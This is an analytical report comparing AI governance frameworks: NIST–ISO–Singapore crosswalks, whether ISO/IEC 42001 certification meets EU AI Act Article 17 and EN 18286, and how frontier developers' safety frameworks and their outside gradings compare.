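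The Singapore crosswalk matches broad groups of provisions. In the version published by NIST (2023), all the fairness items in AI Verify appear beside Govern 4, on the organisation's culture, and again beside Manage 1, on prioritising risks. A later crosswalk, NIST (2025), pairs individual AI Verify items with individual suggested actions from the profile for generative AI, which makes the relevant text easier to find. But it still doesn't record how the provisions in each pair relate, and it matches four different actions under Govern 3.2 to the same item on accountability.

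Some public descriptions of the 2023 exercise went further than the table. Singapore's digital ministry wrote that interoperability of the two countries' frameworks "was achieved" through it (MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*). Rajah & Tann Asia's *Fostering Cross Border AI Deployment* (2023), a law firm's summary, listed it under the heading "AI Standards Equivalency". Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it more modestly, as a guide to how adopting one framework can help a company meet the criteria of the other, which seems more accurate. The ministry may have meant only that companies could now use one text to find the corresponding parts of the other, but a reader could easily take "achieved" to mean that one set of checks would be enough for both frameworks.

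The Japanese comparison is more informative. The two sides first compared definitions of terms such as "reliability", in NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, and then concepts, in *Crosswalk 2*, which has a column for similarities and differences. For instance, *Crosswalk 2* notes that the AI RMF emphasises retiring AI systems safely, while the Japanese guidelines focus on what to disclose to stakeholders afterwards. A plain crosswalk would have shown only that both documents cover retirement.

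For 33 of the 39 topics, the column reads "No differences noted". According to a footnote, this means that no major conceptual difference was identified, but differences may still exist. Risk tolerance is one of the 33, even though companies that use the two frameworks may set very different limits.

### How coverage figures mislead

The figures in this part are illustrative, except where they describe Microsoft's crosswalk or a named study.

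Suppose an expert classifies all 72 rows of that crosswalk, taking the ISO provisions in each row together. She finds that the provisions are equal to the subcategory in 6 rows, a superset of it in 14, a subset of it in 12, and merely intersect with it in 40. Meeting the ISO provisions therefore guarantees that a company meets the subcategory in only 20 rows (6 + 14), or 28% of the total. A consultant could still advertise "100% coverage" because every row has a match.

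The lower figure counts a subcategory about business value the same as one about safety. A customer who cares about only five subcategories might find all or none of them among the 20. The figure also applies in only one direction, so it doesn't show how much of ISO/IEC 42001 a company meets by following the AI RMF.

Another mistake is to assume that two frameworks are related because crosswalks link each of them to a third. Suppose framework A requires activities 1 and 2, B requires 2 and 3, and C requires 3 and 4. A mapper would correctly record a relationship between A and B, which share activity 2, and between B and C, which share activity 3, but A and C have nothing in common. Equality and superset relationships do carry over. If A contains everything in B, and B contains everything in C, then A contains everything in C. A reader can make this inference only if the mapper recorded the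 relationship types.

The published AI crosswalks produce odd results when joined. Microsoft pairs ISO's guidance on human resources with Govern 3.1, on diverse teams. The first Singapore crosswalk pairs Govern 3 with, among other things, an AI Verify item on robustness. Following both links would match ISO's guidance on human resources with an item on robustness.

Some compliance software follows such links automatically. In *The Amplifier Effect*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) examined CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE, two EU-funded platforms for small firms that they describe as their own tools. When a user answers one question, the software finds every question linked to it, directly or through other questions, and copies the answer and the supporting document to all of them.

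In one example, a firm confirms that its cybersecurity risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities and attaches a scan report. The software carries that answer through two other questions and also records that the firm's products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. The second statement can be false even when the first is true, since a firm may assess a vulnerability and sell the product anyway. If the scan covered only one of three components, the error spreads to all four answers.

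Kekatos and colleagues estimate that one answer becomes about ten (1 + 3 × 3) when there are four frameworks and each question links to an average of three questions in each of the other three. They inspected the two platforms' code but did not study users, so they can show that the design allows such errors, though not how often firms make them.

A mapper can also match a mandatory duty with an optional control. Suppose a law contains ten duties, and ISO/IEC 42001 has a provision at least as strict as each of them. Only six of these provisions are mandatory. The other four are Annex A controls, which a company may leave out if it gives a reason. A certified company might therefore meet only six of the duties. If the law requires companies to tell users about serious incidents, a certified company that has left out the control on communicating incidents may be breaking the law.

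This matters for Microsoft's crosswalk, where 34 of the 72 subcategories have matches only in Annex B. Even if every match were perfect, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by itself could guarantee at most the other 38, or 53%. Few companies would leave out all of the related controls, and an auditor could challenge a weak reason for doing so. The customer can check which controls a supplier has included by reading its statement of applicability.

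These mistakes add up. If 8 of the expert's 20 fully covered subcategories depended on optional controls, the certificate would guarantee full coverage of only 12 of the 72 subcategories, or 17%.

### One set of controls for several frameworks

Some researchers want companies to work from a single list of controls that satisfies several frameworks. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) provides one for AI in transport, such as driver assistance and traffic signals. It divides ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and the AI RMF into 154 obligations, and merges these into 12 controls.

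Two obligations were considered for merging only if both required the same action on the same object, such as keeping a risk register. The next questions were whether one document would satisfy an assessor for either obligation, and whether every way of meeting one would also meet the other, which is the one-way test of strictness. The merged control adopted the stricter obligation, or combined the two if neither was stricter.

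Of the three documents, only the EU AI Act specifies in detail what technical documentation must contain, so the merged control follows the Act. For human oversight, the Act describes how people must be able to intervene, while ISO/IEC 42001 requires documented management of oversight. A company could do either without the other, so the merged controls require both.

A company that meets the merged controls should meet all three sources, but this doesn't make the sources equivalent. If one framework requires yearly tests and another requires monthly tests, the merged control requires monthly tests. A company that tests only once a year meets the first framework but fails the second. A merged list is therefore useful for planning compliance, but it can't establish that a company with only an ISO certificate meets the AI RMF.

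Butt and colleagues calculate that a company using all their controls would need 20 documents instead of 37, a reduction of 46%. They acknowledge that this figure describes the structure of their list and that practitioners have yet to test it. Their software confirmed that each of the 154 obligations links to at least one control, but a link can be wrong. The list cites groups 12 to 18 of Annex A, for example A.15 for human oversight, although the annex's nine groups are numbered 2 to 10, and the software didn't detect the mismatch.

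The merged list doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable either, since its control on treating risks only requires companies to reduce them "to acceptable levels".

Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman of the company Credo AI proposed a more general list in 2025, the Unified Control Framework. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), a paper that proposes a complementary scheme, reports that the list has 42 controls for 50 risk scenarios and that Eisenberg and his colleagues tested the mapping against Colorado's AI Act. Colorado has since repealed that act, so this part of the mapping is out of date. The Unified Control Framework also doesn't cover independent checks of whether the people responsible for a control carry it out.

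In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) is more sceptical of merging frameworks and calls crosswalks between individual controls incomplete and sometimes misleading. ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation, the AI RMF organises the work of managing risk, and the EU AI Act regulates particular systems and the companies that supply or use them. A company-wide policy on data quality may satisfy an ISO auditor without showing that the data behind a particular product is good enough.

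The documents also classify risk differently. Under the EU AI Act, credit-scoring software is high-risk because the Act lists that use, while a bank following the AI RMF may measure the risk in its own setting and find it modest. Dhiman proposes that the bank record both conclusions instead of averaging them, and keep one set of evidence linked to each framework. This avoids a false equivalence but makes the record more complicated. The scheme has not been tested in the field, so any saving in work is still a prediction.

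### Automated mapping

Comparing documents by their words alone works poorly. *SMSI* (2026), a paper on automated security analysis, cites earlier work in which Sahu and Speretta used word statistics to suggest relevant groups of security controls. It concludes that such methods can support human judgement but can't replace it.

Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues (2026), in *AspisAI*, tested keyword matching on 26 requirements from four cybersecurity and privacy documents. Compared with a mapping made by hand, the method had an F1 score of about 0.30, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of correct links that the method finds.

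They also compared seven of their own handmade links with NIST's published references. Four (57%) matched exactly. The other three led to different controls in the same ISO family, and they don't count these as errors. With only seven links, one different result would move the figure by 14 percentage points. Someone checking equivalence would also want to know whether those neighbouring controls are equally strict.

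The system can also use a language model to propose further links. It accepts a proposal only if both requirements exist, the relationship type is permitted and the link is consistent with NIST's references. This should keep out invented clauses. But the system may reject a correct link if NIST's references are incomplete, or accept a bad one if they are wrong.

A newer tool, TERE4AI, reads a system's documentation and writes requirements for that system based on the EU AI Act. It also links them to requirements from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission on AI ethics. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five AI ethics experts rated 37 of the requirements the tool wrote for two open source systems. The majority rated nearly all of them correct and agreed with the links. This is encouraging, but the experts were reviewing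 the tool's links, and people making their own may choose different ones.

None of this work measures how often two experts agree when they map the same AI frameworks independently, and there seems to be no such figure for the published crosswalks. Butt and colleagues plan to measure agreement on a sample of their obligations. Until someone does, a verdict such as "equal" or "superset" is best read as one informed opinion, especially where the mapper gives no reason for it.

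### Saving effort and finding gaps

Crosswalks are useful despite these limits. ZDNET's *Singapore and US sync up on AI governance* reported that the joint exercise was meant to reduce the cost of meeting several sets of requirements. A company that has written a risk assessment for ISO/IEC 42001 can use Microsoft's table to find where it might reuse that work under the AI RMF. Even a partial match helps, because extending an existing document is usually quicker than writing a new one. Scarfone and colleagues say that mappings without relationship types "save people a little time" by pointing to text that may be relevant.

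Empty rows in a crosswalk can be more useful than full ones because they show what a framework doesn't cover. In NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, 8 of the AI RMF's 19 categories have no match, including all four under Manage. This makes sense because ISO/IEC 42005 covers assessing an AI system's impact, not responding to its risks. A company that has followed only that standard can see from the blanks that it still has to plan its responses, deal with suppliers' risks and prepare for incidents. The crosswalk used an earlier draft of the standard than Microsoft did, from a stage when larger changes were still possible, so the company should check the blanks against the published text.

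A crosswalk is better at ruling out equivalence than at establishing it. One real gap is enough to show that a framework doesn't suffice for another, but proving that it does requires every provision that matters to be mandatory and at least as strict as its counterpart. Mapping can also expose vague wording or duplication in the documents, which can be corrected in the next version.

The American customer could use Microsoft's crosswalk to pick out the subcategories it cares about and ask the supplier to explain how the ISO provisions in those rows meet them. For Measure 2.11, the supplier could attach its bias tests. For Measure 3.3, it would have to show that rejected applicants can appeal, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't guarantee.

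## Does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate satisfy the EU AI Act?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not satisfy the EU AI Act, although the work needed to get one covers a good part of what the Act requires. Under Article 17, every provider of a high-risk system must have a documented quality management system, which is the set of policies and procedures it uses to make sure its systems comply. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out some of what Article 17 requires, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities, and lets a company exclude other parts. CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate standard for Article 17, EN 18286, which has had legal effect since October 2026.

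### Article 17, item by item

Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) of the British Standards Institution compared six needs under Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 in their July webinar slides, *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*. They found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on a compliance strategy, on reporting serious incidents, or on communicating with authorities and notified bodies. For the other three needs, they found selectable controls or requirements aimed at the organisation as a whole.

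The table below extends the comparison to all 13 items in Article 17(1). The verdicts on items that BSI did not compare are based on the wording of the two documents, and another reader might rate some of them one step higher or lower.

| Item | What the provider needs | Closest match in ISO/IEC 42001 | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment and changes to the system | None | No |
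| (b) | Methods for designing the system and checking the design | Annex A controls on the life cycle | Only through selectable controls |
| (c) | Methods for development and quality control | Annex A controls on the life cycle | Only through selectable controls |
| (d) | Tests before, during and after development | Annex A control on verification and validation | Only through selectable controls |
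| (e) | A list of the technical standards applied, and other means of compliance where they fall short | None | No |
| (f) | Procedures for managing data | Annex A controls on data | Only through selectable controls |
| (g) | The risk management system required by Article 9 | Clauses 6 and 8 | Partly, since the company sets its own criteria |
| (h) | Monitoring of the system once it is on the market | Clause 9, and an Annex A control on operation | Partly, since clause 9 concerns the management system |
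| (i) | Procedures for reporting serious incidents to authorities | None | No |
| (j) | Communication with authorities, notified bodies, customers and others | Clause 7 | Partly, with no specific duty towards authorities |
| (k) | Record-keeping | Clause 7 | Largely |
| (l) | Resources, including security of supply | Clause 7, and Annex A controls on suppliers | Largely |
| (m) | Clear responsibilities for managers and staff | Clause 5 | Largely |

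The certificate comes close on only three items. On four more, the result depends on which controls the company has included, so an assessor would need the statement of applicability. The company with the ranking software could hardly leave out the controls on data and testing, so those four gaps are smaller in practice than they look.

BSI's blanks slightly understate what ISO/IEC 42001 covers. Under one Annex A control, a company identifies and documents what it must report about its systems to interested parties, which can include regulators. But the control doesn't name an authority or set a deadline, and a company may exclude it.

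A company with a procedure for informing its customers of incidents, but none for informing the authorities, could pass its ISO audit and still break the law. Under the Act, a serious incident includes a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. If the ranking software rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin, the company might have to tell the authorities, in most cases within 15 days.

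An annex to *prEN 18286* (2025), CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286, pairs the draft's clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001. It leaves two entries blank: the strategy for regulatory compliance and the whole clause on operation and control, which contains post-market monitoring and incident reporting. The same two entries are blank in the draft's comparison with ISO 9001, a general quality standard that does not address AI.

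The annex pairs the draft's clause on product realisation with the ISO clause called "Operation". But Naderi and colleagues place much of what EN 18286 adds in the product realisation clause, including requirements for each system, testing gates and data procedures. Matched clauses cover the same subject but don't necessarily impose equal duties, as with the crosswalks on NIST's site.

ISO/IEC 42001 also goes further than the Act in places, so neither document covers everything in the other. The law firm Freshfields points out that the standard requires top management to demonstrate leadership on AI, a requirement with no equivalent in the Act.

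### Whose risks?

Adding an incident procedure and a compliance strategy would fill the most obvious gaps, but ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act also differ in purpose. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The paper calls ISO/IEC 42001 "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act.

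The brief gives its authors' views, not an official position. It draws on *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), an earlier review of planned standards, and on a webinar by the Commission's AI Office. The webinar's slides, *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (European Commission, 2024), present the Act as product regulation for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission has since expressed much the same view as the JRC in its published answers on standardisation, writing that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system the Act requires.

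The purpose matters because it determines which harm counts. Suppose the ranking software wrongly rejects 300 qualified applicants a year. Three of them complain, and each complaint costs the company €5,000, for a total of €15,000. Correcting the fault would cost €200,000. If the company considers only its own objectives, it will sensibly accept the risk. Under the Act, the harm is all 300 wrongful rejections, however few people complain.

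The JRC's criticism needs one qualification, because ISO/IEC 42001 does require a company to assess consequences for individuals and societies. An auditor could object if the company ignored the 300 applicants, but the company decides how much weight to give them when it sets its risk criteria. By contrast, the draft of EN 18286, published by the standards retailer iTeh Standards as *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm means injury to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. A loss of profit doesn't count unless it comes with one of these.

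### Europe writes its own standard

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the Act in May 2023, before the Act was final. Their joint AI committee could have adopted or adapted more international work. According to a European Trade Union Confederation newsletter (ETUC, 2024), the committee declined to develop two key standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context". It also took on a new European standard for quality management, which became EN 18286.

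This delayed the work. The Commission had wanted its standards by the end of April 2025, but the draft of EN 18286 didn't go out for comment until that autumn. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that key AI standards could skip the final vote if the comment stage went well, with any remaining comments held over for the next version (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). EN 18286 seems to have gone to a vote anyway, since iTeh Standards lists a vote that closed on 11 June 2026.

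EN 18286 keeps the layout of a management system standard and adds requirements for individual products. A provider lists the AI systems that its quality management system covers and must hold evidence for each one. "Quality" in the draft means meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. In ISO 9001, quality also includes meeting customers' expectations.

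An ISO auditor examines how the company with the ranking software manages AI in general, while someone assessing it against EN 18286 would check how that software meets the Act, from its first design to its retirement.

### Publication and citation

CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 24 July, three days after a BSI webinar had described it as unpublished. A week later, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said the standard "changes everything".

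Publication of EN 18286:2026 changed very little in law. Meeting a harmonised standard counts as meeting the legal duty it covers (a "presumption of conformity") only once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal. The Commission cited EN 18286:2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, on harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems. According to the policy database Digital Policy Alert, the legal effect dates from 14 October 2026.

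ISO/IEC 42001 also became a European standard in 2026, which could easily mislead a buyer. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) confirms that the European version has no technical changes. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2026), lists "None" under the directives or regulations that the standard supports. The "EN" label therefore gives a certificate holder no presumption of conformity with the Act.

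### How far the presumption reaches

A harmonised standard can include an Annex ZA, which shows the legal provisions the standard covers. In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the annex lists all 13 items of Article 17(1), the first sentence of Article 11(1) on technical documentation, and Article 72 on post-market monitoring. A provider should check the final version and any restriction in the Commission's decision before relying on this list.

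The draft annex covers item (g), on risk management, only if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. EN 18286 doesn't supply that system, which a companion standard, prEN 18228, deals with. The annex also leaves out the Act's requirements on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, which other standards are meant to cover.

It is unclear whether the presumption of conformity can cover Article 17. Article 40 of the Act grants the presumption for the requirements that high-risk systems must meet, which the European Commission's standardisation request describes as Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in the next section of the Act and places a duty on the provider. On a strict reading, conformity with EN 18286 would be presumed to satisfy little more than the sentence on technical documentation.

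The EU's legislators seem to have assumed otherwise. In July 2026 they told the Commission to request further standards that would help providers gain a presumption of conformity with both sections, including the one that contains Article 17. Authorities will probably treat EN 18286 as good evidence of compliance with Article 17 in either case, but a court may have to decide whether they are legally bound to do so.

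### The July 2026 amendments

That instruction is part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act. The regulation also postponed most duties for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 17 will now apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

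Systems already on the market by then don't have to meet the new duties unless their design changes significantly. The company with the ranking software may soon lose this exemption if it updates its model every month.

The regulation also rewrote Article 17(2). Providers must apply the 13 items in proportion to their size, but even small providers must be rigorous enough for their systems to comply. A simplified way of setting up the quality management system, previously for companies with fewer than ten staff, is now meant for all small and medium-sized enterprises. By September 2027 the Commission must publish guidance on post-market monitoring with a voluntary template, instead of the compulsory template the Act had planned.

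A new Article 2(13) contains its own equivalence test. The Commission can limit certain duties under the Act, including those in Article 17, for AI in products where another EU product law gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection" of health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027.

Like the WTO's food safety rules, the test compares protection rather than activities, so the Commission will have to decide how much protection each law gives. The test covers only certain EU product laws, which excludes both ISO/IEC 42001 and foreign frameworks.

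### What a certified company can reuse

The certificate still has value. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between the two standards as high for scope, documents, management responsibility, planning, support, and performance evaluation. They describe ISO/IEC 42001 as supplying the "management chassis" of EN 18286. The law firm CMS concluded from the draft that most organisations could adapt an existing system rather than rebuild it. BSI has an interest in this view because it sells certification against ISO/IEC 42001, but the draft's correspondence annex supports it for the same areas.

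Most of what the company can reuse is the evidence behind the certificate. Its document controls, training records, internal audits and descriptions of responsibilities should need little change. Its risk register is a good start for item (g), but the company must review it again and consider harm to applicants separately from harm to itself. Impact assessments will help with this.

Records of data management and testing can support items (b) to (d) and (f) if they cover the ranking software. A company-wide testing policy isn't enough, because an assessor would want to know which version of the software the company tested, on whose applications, against which requirements, and what it did about any failures.

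The company then has to write the missing parts: a compliance strategy, a plan for monitoring the software after sale, and procedures for dealing with the authorities and reporting serious incidents to them. It also has to complete a conformity assessment and apply the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU law.

Providers of hiring software check their own quality systems against Article 17, so they don't necessarily need another certificate. One of BSI's slides says that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment, which is wrong for hiring software. A customer may still prefer an outside opinion, particularly on a supplier it doesn't know.

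### A quality system is not a measured level of safety

EN 18286 deals more directly with the product than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but most of its requirements still concern processes. Naderi and colleagues note that it is neither a procedure for assessing whether a product conforms nor a risk management system. The draft lets a provider choose how to show that it meets each of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, using harmonised standards, specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards, or its own technical solution.

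The companion standards may narrow a provider's choice of metrics and thresholds, but they are unlikely to set many limits. The JRC expected that standards could not prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, and it wanted them to require providers to show that their choices are appropriate. This is stricter than letting a company choose freely, because an assessor can reject a poor justification.

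Two sellers of hiring software could still justify different limits on the gap between the wrongful rejection rates of men and women, such as two percentage points and six. If each seller tests every version and corrects any that exceeds its limit, an assessor might reasonably find that both quality systems conform to EN 18286, even if the product with the six-point limit later turned out to breach Article 9 or discrimination law.

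## Do frontier developers' safety frameworks set the same bar?

Frontier developers' safety frameworks share a structure but set different bars. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all name dangerous capabilities, test for them and set safeguards for them. But a model that would halt development at OpenAI could stay under Anthropic's existing safeguards. Researchers have graded the frameworks, and grading helps to find missing commitments but can't show that two frameworks are equivalent. Some developers also reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival has weaker ones.

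### The common structure

A developer first defines capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do to pose a severe risk. It then runs evaluations to check whether a model has reached a threshold. Each threshold requires certain safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or security against theft of the model's weights. Finally, someone decides whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or continue developing it.

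*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how thresholds and safeguards should ideally fit together. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model doubles the share of novices who pass a test of laboratory planning. The framework might then require filters that stop at least 99% of attempts in a named set of attacks. The developer should explain why 99% keeps residual risk within its tolerance, and pause if the filters stop only 95%. Real frameworks are much less specific.

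The current versions differ in age and in who decides. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July and leaves the final decision on a risk assessment to the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the framework's new governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

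A comparison also has to use the right documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit Californian and EU requirements. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, while the Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic likewise addresses some legal requirements in separate documents.

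OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework because its Astra model had come close to the highest cybersecurity threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed that threshold.

### Help with biological weapons

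Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns people with little training, and the higher one mostly concerns new weapons.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold: who gets help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background |
| Lower threshold: what the model does | Significantly helps them "create/obtain and deploy" weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
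| Lower threshold: baseline | None stated | Tools available in 2021 |
| Lower threshold: safeguards | Existing "ASL-3" protections or better | OpenAI's "High" standard for security, and for misuse safeguards before release |
| Higher threshold: what the model does | Replaces a scarce, world-leading specialist, so that a well-resourced team can develop and deploy a novel weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a regulated or novel agent without human intervention |
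| Higher threshold: baseline | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | None in the threshold, but the general criteria mention tools from 2021 |
| Higher threshold: safeguards | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards include filters, access controls, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security for the model's weights.

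Read literally, neither of the two lower thresholds is at least as strict as the other, because a model could cross either one alone. A model that helps a novice make a known agent, but not use it, crosses OpenAI's threshold but perhaps not Anthropic's, which also mentions deployment. A model that helps a novice obtain and use an existing weapon, but not make one, crosses Anthropic's threshold but perhaps not OpenAI's. Staff at either company would probably still take both models seriously.

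The gap is wider at the higher threshold. Suppose a model connected to laboratory equipment could produce a known, regulated agent without human help. OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Because the agent isn't novel, the model would reach only Anthropic's lower threshold, and Anthropic could continue with its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic says it might pause anyway, but its policy doesn't require it to.

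The baseline matters because both companies try to measure how much a model adds. Suppose a team has a 2% chance of building a weapon with the tools of 2021, 3% with the best models of 2023 and 6% with a new model. The new model triples the chance by the first baseline and doubles it by the second. If "significant" meant multiplying the chance by at least 2.5, the increase would be significant only by the 2021 baseline. Neither company states such a multiple, so its evaluators have to decide how much help counts as significant.

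Both baselines at least stay fixed. If a developer compared each model with the previous one, the chance could rise from 2% to 3%, then to 4.5% and 6.75%. It would more than triple over three releases without doubling in any one of them.

The required safeguards are just as hard to compare. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind now applies a "Security Level 2+" standard, which is the second level of a scale by the research organisation RAND plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as criminal groups. Anthropic uses its own ASL-3 standard, and in May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that standard covers. Google DeepMind's standard may therefore be stricter about employees, but confirming this would require comparing the actual controls. For risks from novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND's fourth level,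 but it doesn't commit to doing so alone.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks don't set a limit on residual risk. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

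### AI that speeds up AI research

The thresholds for AI that accelerates AI research are easier to compare because they contain numbers. Anthropic's threshold is crossed if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and if the automation of research plausibly explains much of the doubling. OpenAI's highest threshold is crossed if developing a new generation of model takes one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. A company progressing three times as fast as both baselines, largely because of automated research, would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

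OpenAI's response is stronger, however, because it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans measures such as logging all critical AI development, testing its models for hidden goals and publishing its findings. OpenAI also has an earlier threshold, which a model reaches if it is as useful as giving every researcher a capable engineering assistant, and a model can reach its highest threshold by a second route, as a superhuman research agent. Anthropic's measures would begin sooner than OpenAI's halt but are less drastic, so a regulator would have to decide whether timing or severity matters more before calling either framework stricter.

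Anthropic has already had to apply its definition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on current ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed the relevant section of Anthropic's August risk report without redactions. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the report's figures and thought the company might plausibly have met the threshold by mid-July. But most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. A threshold that contains a number can evidently still be hard to apply, even for people with the same definition and much the same data.

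### Grading the documents

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They derived the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score for each company on each criterion, along with quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The study calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on every criterion.

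| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Decisions, oversight, audit and transparency | 20% | 75% |

The overall ceiling is 54%, the average of the four dimensions' ceilings, as expected if the dimensions are weighted equally. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, which is 20 points below the ceiling. Even the top-scoring framework was therefore less strict than other companies' frameworks on some criteria.

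All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and seven scored zero on internal audit. A company could therefore match its rivals and still have a weak framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores may partly reflect how new the field is; aviation, by comparison, has had decades to develop its practices.

The scores also predate changes to two of the policies. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the 34% applies to the earlier version, and Google DeepMind revised its own in April.

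METR has also compared the frameworks, describing their common elements without scoring them. A regulator deciding on equivalence might find that more useful than a ranking, because a list of elements shows where to start comparing the actual requirements. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, grades companies on their wider safety practices as well as their frameworks. The edition of its AI Safety Index that Stelling and colleagues cite uses 33 indicators in six domains. A company could therefore do well in one grading exercise and badly in the other without either set of graders being wrong.

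### Equal totals with opposite weaknesses

Suppose two invented frameworks receive these scores.

| | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 60% | 20% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 20% | 60% |
| Risk treatment | 60% | 20% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 60% |
| Total with equal weights | 40% | 40% |
| Total if treatment counts for 40% and the rest for 20% each | 44% | 36% |
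| Total if governance counts for 40% and the rest for 20% each | 36% | 44% |

A company that follows A looks for many risks and has good safeguards, but nobody independent checks its decisions. A company that follows B has clear limits and strong oversight but few safeguards to oversee. The equal totals don't show these differences, and a modest change in the weights is enough to put either framework ahead.

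If one framework scores at least as high as another in every dimension, no set of weights can reverse their order. When each scores higher in some dimensions, as A and B do here, the ranking depends on what the grader considers important. It helps to publish the score for each dimension and to set a minimum for each. With a minimum of 50%, both A and B would fail.

Two frameworks could score equally on every criterion without being equivalent. For example, two companies could both get 50% for their safeguards, one with filters but poor security and the other with good security but no filters. According to a heading in the study's limitations section, the grades reflect the presence of commitments, not their quality.

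### Would other graders agree?

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgement. They published their reasons, so a second grader can check any score, but that isn't the same as grading the text from scratch. A fair test of the scoring would have several people grade the same frameworks against the same criteria without seeing each other's scores.

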